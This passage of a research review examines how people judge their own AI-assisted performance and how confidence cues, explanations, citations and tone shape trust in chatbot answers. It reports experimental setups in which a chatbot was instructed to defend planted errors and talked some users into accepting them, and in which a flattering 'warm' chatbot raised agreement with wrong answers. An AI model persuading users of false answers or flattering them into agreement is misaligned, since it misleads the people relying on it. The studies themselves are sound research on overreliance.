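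With AI, the weaker person therefore still overestimates more than the stronger one, though the difference is smaller. The participants showed the same pattern. In Study 1, the lowest-scoring group averaged 10.8 and overestimated by 4.5 points, while the 22 top scorers all got 16 and overestimated by 1.7. These figures contradict Dolan (2025), who wrote in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* that low and high performers inflated their scores by similar amounts. The evidence that noise was above 1 did disappear. But in Study 2 the plausible range for AI users ran from 0.93 to 1.36, so a weaker Dunning–Kruger effect may well remain.

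A low score is also a weaker sign of low skill when people use AI. If everyone were equally skilled and had a 67% chance of solving each problem, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 2.1. The actual standard deviation for AI users in Study 2 was 2.4. For unaided people it was 3.6, compared with about 2.2 from luck alone. AI users' scores depended much less on their own ability, so ranking them by score no longer separated the skilled from the unskilled.

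Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware of how well they did. We don't know whether people who are bad at logic are worse at judging their AI-assisted work. To find out, researchers would have to test people's logic without AI before testing them with it.

### Do people who know more about AI judge themselves worse?

After the test, AI users filled in a 31-item questionnaire about their AI literacy, covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. People who reported more technical understanding tended to overestimate their scores more. The correlation was 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2, so technical understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in how far people misjudged their scores. Someone whose reported technical understanding was one standard deviation above average overestimated their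 score by roughly 0.7 of a question more than an average user did.

The correlations were 0.10 and 0.14 for critical appraisal, and 0.05 and 0.09 for practical use. Only the 0.14 was statistically significant. In Study 2, people who reported more technical understanding were also somewhat worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (a correlation of −0.21 with AUC), but there was no reliable link in Study 1.

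Press accounts claimed more than this. Aalto University described the finding as a "reversal" of the Dunning–Kruger effect and quoted Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Hudson's headline, *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, repeats the idea. In these studies, the best performers overestimated least, whereas in a reversal they would have overestimated most. People who reported more AI literacy didn't score noticeably higher or lower than others.

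It's also doubtful that the questionnaire measured knowledge. People who tend to rate themselves generously will do so on both the test and the questionnaire, which would produce a correlation even if knowing about AI had no effect. And because the questionnaire came last, people who thought they had done well with ChatGPT may have concluded that they understood AI.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) say in *How to Assess AI Literacy* that self-reported AI literacy doesn't match tested literacy. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own skill with generative AI didn't predict how they managed their use of it or how well they did on the final task. So the result is better read as a sign that people who say they understand AI are slightly more overconfident, rather than as a warning against learning about it.

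### Better work without better understanding

Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues that AI separates four things that normally move together: the work a person produces, how well they understand it, how highly they rate themselves, and how accurate that rating is. He expects AI to improve the work much more than the understanding. People then judge themselves by the work, so their ratings become less accurate or at best stay as inaccurate as before. He objects to the popular idea that AI simply pushes everyone up the Dunning–Kruger curve.

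Koch expects overconfidence to be less of a problem among people who have other evidence of their ability, such as expertise or outside feedback. He also cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence relied too little on the AI.

Study 2 fits part of this account, since estimates rose about as much as scores did. The higher estimates were reasonable, though, because the researchers had asked how many problems people solved using the AI, and the AI had helped. Koch describes the gap between score and estimate as wider with AI, but this is true only in comparison with the older sample.

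His argument depends on people mistaking the AI's contribution for their own, which *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition* calls "erroneous attribution of success". The AI users in Study 1 mostly avoided this error. They thought they would have scored 11.6 without the AI, about five points less than with it. That estimate is still higher than the roughly 9.5 that people score unaided, but unaided people in Study 2 believed they had scored 13.6. If anything, using the AI seems to have made people more modest about their own ability, though this compares two different studies.

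Koch relies on a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students for evidence of how people perform afterwards without the AI, which Fernandes and colleagues didn't test. Students who practised maths with a standard GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better during practice and 17% worse on a later exam without it. According to *Designing Against Deskilling*, the students didn't recognise that their performance had declined.

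Newer studies disagree about whether people overestimate themselves after using an AI. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 participants each used one of four assistants to learn about an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. Those with a standard chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* also points towards inflated confidence. In its second study, 300 people planned events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. Some, chosen at random, saw a GPT-4 plan from which the researchers had removed one key step. Seeing the plan made people more confident in the AI and in their own planning. People who relied on the AI wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step.

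Other studies found people too pessimistic. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people who practised fractions with an AI then underestimated their scores on a test without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students expected to get about 37% of a test right, whether or not they had access to AI, but averaged 51%. *Beyond Access* (2026), a small study of one statistics course, found that students with unrestricted use of a chatbot tended to be underconfident, while those without one tended to be overconfident.

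The students in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* also estimated how much AI would add to their scores. Those without access expected a gain of 25.5 percentage points. Those with access, most of whom had used it in the first session, estimated their own gain at 3.0 points, close to the actual average of 3.9, but they expected AI to raise other people's scores by 11.2 points. Some experience with AI seems to have given them a realistic view of their own gain but not of other people's.

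These studies asked people to judge different things, and a feeling of understanding, confidence in a plan and a predicted test score don't necessarily change together. Taking a test without the AI may also remind people how much they had depended on it. Few researchers have compared such judgements with results. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning*, a review covering 2016 to 2026, includes 56 studies from after ChatGPT's release, nearly all of which measured how learners manage their own learning. Only one study in the whole review measured how accurately learners judged themselves.

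### Handing over memory or judgement

Some of the disagreement may depend on which part of the work people hand over. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) asked people to make diagnostic decisions with different amounts of AI support for memory and for judgement. Confidence matched accuracy best among people without support. People became overconfident when the AI supported only their judgement, and underconfident when it supported both memory and judgement.

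This differs from Study 2, where unaided people were no better calibrated than AI users. People solving logic problems get little sign that they have fallen for a bad argument, while people making a diagnosis may notice that they can't remember the relevant facts. An AI that supplies the facts would remove that warning. But losing the warning wouldn't explain why support for both memory and judgement made people underconfident. Perhaps people who had contributed so little no longer felt that the decision was theirs.

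*Harder Than You Think* reports eight experiments with 2,440 people on outside help with memory and problem-solving. People judged their own abilities more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to choose to get it. Fernandes and colleagues required participants to prompt the AI for every problem, and the answers came within moments, so participants had neither the delay nor the choice. People who try a problem first and then decide to ask may have a better idea of how much of the answer is their own.

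## Which features of an AI answer make people surer than they should be?

People who can't check an AI's answer have to judge it by cues such as how smoothly it reads, how long it is, how certain it sounds, and whether it comes with reasons or sources. These cues help only if they are more common in right answers than in wrong ones. In experiments, longer and more assured answers made people more confident even when those answers were no more likely to be right. The evidence on explanations and citations is more mixed.

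*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of research on AI fabrications, reports that users commonly read fluent, well-structured text as a sign of credibility even when its content is false. Fluency is probably some evidence of knowledge when a person is speaking, since people who know little about a subject often hesitate or misuse its vocabulary. But a language model can write equally smoothly whether its facts are right or wrong.

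The effect of fluency alone is hard to test, because nearly everything a modern chatbot writes is fluent. But researchers can test whether people who read a chatbot's answers can tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

### The model's probabilities and its users' confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in AI answers with the model's internal probabilities, which users never see. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025.

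A language model writes by calculating how likely each next piece of text is. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities it assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and scale them to add up to 100%. The model confidence is the probability of the letter it picks. Steyvers and colleagues measured this for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, using 350 exam questions for each. They also had GPT-4o mini answer 336 trivia questions, then asked it whether each of its answers was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true" as the model confidence.

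In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with the AI's answer and its usual explanation, and estimated the chance that the AI's answer, rather than one they had submitted, was right. But in the multiple-choice experiments people also chose an answer, and 82% of the time they chose the AI's.

The researchers call the difference between people's calibration error and the model's the "calibration gap". The "discrimination gap" is the difference in AUC.

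| | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM 2, multiple choice | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, people | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| **Calibration gap** | 0.160 | 0.137 | 0.024 |
| AUC, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, people | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| **Discrimination gap** | 0.162 | 0.144 | 0.188 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities were a much better guide to which answers were right, but little of that information reached the reader.

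For trivia, people's overall confidence was about as well calibrated as the model's, so the calibration gap was small. But people had little idea which answers were wrong, and the discrimination gap was the largest of the three.

Some of the miscalibration may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many that the models answered with low confidence. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a broader set of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the ones in the experiment, so a user who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident by 22 points. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which scored 51% on the full set and 50% on the selected questions, and whose users had the largest calibration error.

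People who expected to get more than half the questions on a topic right on their own were no better calibrated about GPT-3.5's answers than other people, and there was no good evidence that they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Longer answers and surer wording

In the second experiment, 179 people saw answers in one of nine styles. The AI wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For example, one question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together (the correct answer is velocity). One participant might read a paragraph about the conservation of momentum, while another read only that the AI was sure of its answer.

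People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. The AI chose each answer before writing the explanation, so a long explanation was no sign that the answer was right. The median long explanation had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the median short one between 24 and 34.

Long explanations didn't help people find mistakes. Average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people process explanations shallowly and use length as a rough guide to accuracy.

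The AI's wording also clearly affected people's confidence, which was lowest when the AI wrote that it was "not sure", higher when it wrote "somewhat sure", and highest when it wrote "sure". The researchers showed each question about equally often with each wording, so in this experiment "sure" was no more common with right answers than with wrong ones. This probably helps explain why AUC was so low, since the wording influenced people's ratings but was unrelated to accuracy.

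It was reasonable for participants to go by how sure the AI sounded. We normally take it as useful information when a doctor or a plumber admits to being unsure, and participants had no way of knowing that the AI's wording was arbitrary. The same habit leads people to trust a chatbot too much when it sounds sure of everything.

### When the wording matches the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the AI's wording reflected its model confidence. They reused the ratings from the second experiment, keeping only those where the wording happened to match the model confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched if model confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" if it was above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" if it was above 75%.

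| | Usual explanations | Matched wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error, people** | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| **AUC, people** | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Both measures improved for all three models. The improvements are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration error was 0.203 and AUC was 0.649, both still better than with the usual explanations. A further experiment with 81 people and less formulaic wording gave similar results.

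Matched wording improved people's confidence but didn't make their answers more accurate. Across both experiments, people who used GPT-3.5 got 51% of the questions right, while the AI got 52%. When people in the multiple-choice experiments rejected the AI's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% if they had kept it. People can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. That knowledge would have been more useful if participants had been free to look the answer up or leave the question blank.

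### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

A good reason should be harder to find for a wrong answer than for a right one, so an explanation should give some indication of whether an answer is correct. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested how much explanations help people check facts. Each of the 80 participants judged 20 claims, half of them false. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players.

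One group saw only the claims. Another also saw a verdict and a short explanation from ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, and a third saw the ten most relevant passages from Wikipedia. These are the shares of claims they judged correctly:

| | Claim only | ChatGPT's explanation | Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 59% | 74% | 73% |
| Claims ChatGPT got right | 61% | 87% | 79% |
| Claims ChatGPT got wrong | 49% | 35% | 54% |

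Overall, the explanations were as useful as the passages, and people took about one minute per claim with them instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people with no help, and worse than chance. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they went along with it because they knew nothing about the subject.

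When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, but then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make their remaining mistakes harder to notice.

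For another group, Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers for games won. ChatGPT repeated that ranking when it argued for the claim, but when it argued against the claim, it wrote that he ranks fifth, which is correct. Someone who read only the first argument would have found nothing wrong with it. An AI's ability to explain an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

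It's less clear that explanations make people overconfident. Participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale, which was converted to run from 0 to 1. Among people who had some kind of help, average confidence in wrong judgements was above 0.6. But people who read the Wikipedia passages were more confident than people who read ChatGPT's explanations, both when they were right and when they were wrong. With only 16 people in each group, that difference is weak evidence. Still, the study supports the claim that wrong explanations mislead people much better than the claim that they inflate confidence more than other sources do.

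### Citations, good and bad

Citations can be a sign of a better answer, because an AI that has looked something up may well be more reliable than one that hasn't. When Si and colleagues supplied GPT-3.5 with Wikipedia passages, its verdicts were right 78.0% of the time, compared with 59.5% without them. But the cited source may not support the answer, and readers find out only if they open it.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how links affect people's opinion of an answer. In spring 2024 they showed 4,927 American adults real answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. The text was the same for everyone, but only some people saw the links. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Li and Aral call the average of these ratings "trust", though it refers to trust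 in a single answer, not in AI generally.

Links raised the average rating by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, a small effect that was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions.

The researchers replaced one link in some of the answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Ratings fell by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. Even the largest plausible drop, about 0.05 points, would have cancelled only about half the benefit of having links. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer, but there was no sign that they noticed the bad ones.

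The paper's abstract says that links increase trust even when they are "incorrect or hallucinated". Since the researchers replaced only one link per answer, the experiment provides little evidence about answers with several invented sources. In a more natural example, Google's own answer on how governments fight inflation mistakenly included raising spending and cutting taxes, which are ways to fight deflation, and cited an article about deflation. Links significantly raised people's ratings of this answer too.

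Some participants saw a line stating what percentage of users had found information on the topic helpful. The researchers had picked the percentages at random, but they had a larger effect than the links. Ratings were 0.21 points lower when the figure was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%.

None of these participants had to submit an answer, so the study didn't measure confidence in the sense used here. But a better opinion of the AI can lead to mistakes. In a study of the effects of a warm tone, Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted their chatbot more were less accurate when it was wrong.

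### More confident after searching, right or wrong

In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler, 2025), 22 people answered four yes-or-no health questions and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then used a web search and a GPT-3.5 chatbot, shown side by side, as they liked, before answering and rating their confidence again.

| Question (right answer) | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
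|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? (No) | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? (Yes) | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? (Yes) | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Does traction help low back pain? (No) | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |

Afterwards, people were about as confident in their answers on traction, which only three of the 22 got right, as in their answers on melatonin, which 21 got right.

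The results can't be blamed on the chatbot alone, because most people used both the chat and web search on the two questions where accuracy fell. Only three people used the chat alone on the first and one on the second. Mayerhofer and colleagues also cite earlier research in which ordinary web searches raised people's confidence whether or not they found the right answer. They thought people misplaced their trust in both tools, especially the chat, because it was easy to use and its answers seemed perfect.

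People got worse on the two questions where the correct answer was "no" and improved on the two where it was "yes". It may simply be easier to find something in favour of a treatment than a clear statement that it doesn't work. With only four questions, we can't be sure this is the reason.

### Models overrate their own answers

A chatbot may be too optimistic when users ask how sure it is of an answer. In June 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six openly available models to rate how likely an answer was to be correct, presenting it either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They did this for each question's four options, always supplying the answer themselves, so the two versions differed only in whose answer it appeared to be.

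The models assigned higher confidence to answers that appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 points when the researchers read the confidence from internal probabilities, 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose a label such as "high". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. The bias was largest for verbal labels, which are the closest to what people read in a chat.

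Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's ratings for them should add up to 100%. The average total was 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared to be the user's.

Much of the problem seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, the six models' average calibration error was about 0.06. Afterwards, in the usual chat format, it was about 0.22, although the models had also become slightly more accurate.

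Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound surer than its probabilities warrant, but didn't test either. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. If this is the reason, users' preferences have helped make the models more convincing than they should be. The other is that once a model has written an answer, it may produce whatever text best fits that answer.

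### Answering without knowing

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) uses difficult factual questions to test whether models guess or decline to answer when they lack the necessary knowledge. The original *AA-Omniscience* had 6,000 questions in six fields, and Artificial Analysis later removed those that had become too easy. When the test first came out, only four of 40 models got more questions right than wrong, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

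The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread:

Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. It leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so a high rate doesn't mean that most of the model's answers are wrong. A model that got 99 of 100 questions right and guessed wrongly on the last would have a rate of 100%.

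The rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and non-answers. In autumn 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. If a model with that rate answered 65% of questions correctly, it would answer about 21% wrongly and give a partial answer or none to the other 14%.

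For two models, we can work out roughly how often they were wrong overall, because the company also publishes a net score, which appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), a hallucination rate of 50%. That implies these approximate results:

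| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 got more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but its full answers were about three times as likely to be wrong. These questions are much harder than most that people ask, so both models would be wrong less often in everyday use. But someone who copied an answer to one of these questions and felt 90% sure of it would be slightly underconfident with Gemini 4 Carbon and about 11 points overconfident with Claude Opus 5.5, even if the two answers read the same.

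## How often do people check an AI answer, and who does?

In a large collection of real conversations, users questioned fewer than a third of the checkable answers they replied to. But chat logs don't show any checking that people do elsewhere. Researchers who recorded which web pages people opened found that checking depended far more on the person than on the answer, and that people were no more likely to check when the AI was wrong.

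### Questioning an answer in the chat

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines 489,283 replies that users sent after a chatbot's answer, taken from 98,007 conversations dated no later than October 2025. Some users had publicly shared their ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity conversations, and others had agreed to let researchers collect their ChatGPT conversations.

A language model sorted the replies. Suppose a chatbot writes that applications close on Friday, according to an agency's official notice. A user who asks where the notice gives that date is checking, one who replies that the notice gives Monday is challenging, and one who carries on without doing either is accepting. Biswas and Lin call both checking and challenging "scrutiny". They excluded the quarter of replies that didn't engage with a checkable claim or recommendation. Of the remaining 368,644 replies,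 28.7% showed scrutiny.

The true rate could be lower because the data leave out the last answer in each conversation, which gets no reply. If we count one unquestioned final answer per conversation, the rate falls to about 23%, and including people who asked a single question and left would lower it further. The true rate could also be higher, because a human reviewer disagreed with 19% of the "accepting" labels in a sample, and some of those replies may have been checks or challenges that the model missed.

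Users also don't always need to be vigilant to question an answer. When code crashes, for example, something is obviously wrong. This may be why 14.0% of technical conversations, compared with 5.2% of writing conversations, were in the tenth with the most scrutiny, where users questioned at least 70% of the answers.

Biswas and Lin also found that the ratio of checks to acceptances was 83% higher after an answer that included a refusal, 47% higher after a disclaimer and 23% higher after a suggestion to verify something. It was only 10% higher after hedged wording. Confident wording made no clear difference to checking, although it made readers surer of an answer in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

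These comparisons don't show that the wording caused the checking, since chatbots may hedge more on subjects where users already have doubts. The features also predicted users' replies poorly, with an AUC of 0.55, barely above chance. The topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation were slightly better predictors, with an AUC of 0.59.

Users who wanted to check an answer often had no source to open. About 32% of the answers seemed to appeal to research, reports or experts, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address. The 32% is probably too high, because the software that detected these appeals was right only about two-thirds of the time in a small test. The 1.3% may be too low, because the saved conversations could lack sources that users saw on screen.

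### Checks that leave no trace in the chat

A user who doesn't question an answer may be satisfied with it, may not care, or may have left to look it up. An experiment by Yazan and colleagues gives some idea of how much users check answers outside the conversation.

The 199 participants answered six questions, each shown with an answer from a chatbot running GPT-4.1. Three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could write to the chatbot, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

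On average, people opened at least one other page for 62% of the questions but wrote to the chatbot for only 22%. For about half of all questions, they opened a page without writing to the chatbot, so a researcher with only the chat logs would have missed about four-fifths of the questions for which people looked elsewhere.

People rarely opened the sources linked in the chatbot's answers. These sources made up only 1% of the pages they visited, not counting AI tools. People who wanted to check an answer evidently preferred to search for themselves.

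The 62% is probably higher than we'd find in everyday life. Every question came with a search button, and participants knew that the extension was recording them. Most people who began the survey gave up when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may not be typical. Opening a page also doesn't show that someone read it. Yazan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which chatbot users visited fewer websites than search engine users but got results that were no worse.

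### Some people always check

Of the 199 participants, 82 opened a web page other than an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 never opened one. If everyone had been equally likely to check each time, we'd expect about six people to check every question and about two to check none. The question itself made almost no difference to whether people checked.

Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to how often people checked its answers either. The estimate is imprecise, so the odds of checking could have been up to about 1.7 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones, or the reverse. But if people had a good sense of when the chatbot was wrong, we'd expect them to check those answers more. They did open more ordinary web pages for questions they thought were hard for a chatbot, but that belief also led them to reject right answers.

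Trust in chatbots had the strongest link with checking. For a given question, people whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about one-fifteenth the odds of opening an ordinary web page and nearly three times the odds of writing to the chatbot. If they checked an answer, they tended to do so with the chatbot that gave it.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that people's existing trust in AI affects whether they check its answers. But like Shaw and Nave, they measured trust after the questions, so some people may have reported low trust because they had checked and found errors.

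Knowledge of chatbots had no clear link with checking their answers. Yazan and colleagues measured this knowledge by asking people how familiar they were with terms such as "token" and "hallucination". But people who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong. They may have been better at judging what they found.

Biswas and Lin also found that scrutiny clustered in certain conversations, but less strongly. Differences between conversations accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scrutiny. Their data covered a much wider range of tasks and didn't follow individual people from one conversation to the next, so the two results are compatible.

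### When a search finds the same mistake

People who opened more ordinary web pages weren't more accurate. The choice of questions probably explains much of this, because Yazan and colleagues took the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading search results.

One question was which non-primate animals were the first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became better known, and several websites list elephants as the first. When the chatbot also answered "Asian elephants", a participant who looked it up could easily find a page with the same answer. Many participants said they checked whether sources agreed, which is sensible but fails when the sources contain the same mistake.

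People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more than usual. The tools may have helped, or the people who used them may have been better at finding answers anyway.

The experiment also gives some evidence that confidence can follow accuracy when people are free to look things up. When the chatbot was wrong, people whose confidence was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of being right, perhaps because those who had found good evidence against its answer felt surer than those who accepted it. When the chatbot was right, confidence had no detectable link with accuracy. Confidence also didn't show which questions were hard. The question about when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right had by far the lowest accuracy, but average confidence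 on it was 7.5 out of 10, in the middle of the range for the six questions.

### A friendly tone

Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a neutral or a warm version of the chatbot. The warm version gave the same facts but began with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated its warmth at 5.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 for the neutral version.

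When the chatbot was wrong, people had about twice the odds of agreeing with the warm version (p = 0.03). For an otherwise average participant, this would raise the chance of agreeing from roughly 35% to 53%.

Yazan and colleagues stress that warmth significantly increased agreement only with wrong answers. But the odds of agreeing with right answers rose by nearly as much (p = 0.057, just above the usual threshold). With all answers combined, the odds of agreeing were about 1.6 times as high (p = 0.077). A friendly tone may make people somewhat more likely to agree whether the answer is right or wrong, but the evidence even for that is modest, and the results don't suggest that the effect is particular to wrong answers.

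The warm tone had no clear effect on how often people checked the chatbot's answers, and it didn't clearly make them less accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Only seven people mentioned tone when explaining how they decided what to believe, and four of them viewed it negatively. One complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

### What people say about their checking

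After the task, Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust or doubt the chatbot's answers. They sorted the replies by what people wrote about checking, which we can compare with the pages that people opened:

| | What people wrote | What the browser recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Always checked | 33 | 82 |
| Sometimes checked | 115 | 54 |
| Never checked, or didn't mention checking | 51 | 63 |

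The right-hand column counts ordinary web pages only. Eight of the 63 people in the last row used other AI tools instead.

Most people said they checked selectively, for example when an answer sounded wrong, but in practice nearly three-quarters checked either every question or none. Yazan and colleagues consider the two sets of results consistent because both show that people differ in their habits, but the sizes of the groups differ greatly between the two sets.

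People weren't asked how often they checked, so they may have been explaining how they chose between conflicting sources. Treating such descriptions as a record of behaviour would be risky. So would treating what developers told Wu and colleagues about reviewing their agents' code that way, since that survey had no logs to compare with their answers.

### Signs in the mouse and keyboard

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in how people worked. They recruited 77 people from two universities to do three kinds of task with a GPT-4 chatbot that gave planted errors:

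- **Survival ranking:** order 15 items by how useful they would be on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without it.
- **Article summary:** summarise a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's version contained 11 errors.
- **Trip planning:** collect information for a visit to Copenhagen. The chatbot's suggestions contained 20 errors, such as wrong admission prices.

People had 15 minutes for each task. For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance by the share of planted errors that remained in the finished work. For the ranking, they measured how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, each lasting 10 to 60 seconds, and the researchers found five patterns:

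| Task | People who relied more on wrong answers | People who relied less on them |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Summary and trip | – | Read the task page carefully at the start |
| Ranking | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items themselves |
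| Summary | Scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text | Edited particular words and phrases |
| Ranking | Paused, then wrote to the chatbot again | – |

The last pattern covered only nine people, but it shows that someone can question a wrong answer and still accept it. This is surprising because a pause and a follow-up question look like signs of care. One person asked the chatbot, "But there is no air on the moon?", which Biswas and Lin would probably count as scrutiny. The researchers had told the chatbot to stick to its errors and defend them, and some people gave in. One wrote that they had explained why they disagreed and "it convinced me".

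Liu and colleagues don't report how often these signs correctly identify people who accept errors, and they say they have too little data to build a predictive model. The software found 154 groups of similar behaviour, of which 54 passed the researchers' reliability tests and 18 were linked to significantly high or low overreliance. The stretches of activity overlapped, so one person could supply many nearly identical examples, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

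Some of the patterns are also almost the same as the result, because anyone who pastes a faulty paragraph without editing it will keep its errors. The same behaviour can have other causes, such as the time limit or a lack of interest in the task.

The researchers didn't ask people during the tasks how confident they were, because asking might have changed their behaviour. The logs therefore can't show whether those who paused and then accepted a wrong answer still doubted it.

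### Invented citations in court

Some lawyers don't check AI answers before filing them, even though they have strong reasons to. An invented case is one of the easier AI errors to catch, since anyone can look for it in court records. But in 2023 P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. He remarked that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

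Some lawyers don't check their next filing even after being caught citing fake cases. Masnick (2026), in *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases*, describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, whose corrected brief contained more invented cases. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs after finding false citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The judge also found that the lawyer had relied on inaccurate accounts of court decisions. Those errors are harder to catch because a reader has to read the case, not just confirm that it exists.

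Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. But Hicks notes that most of them involve people representing themselves. The total is therefore weaker evidence about professionals than it might seem.

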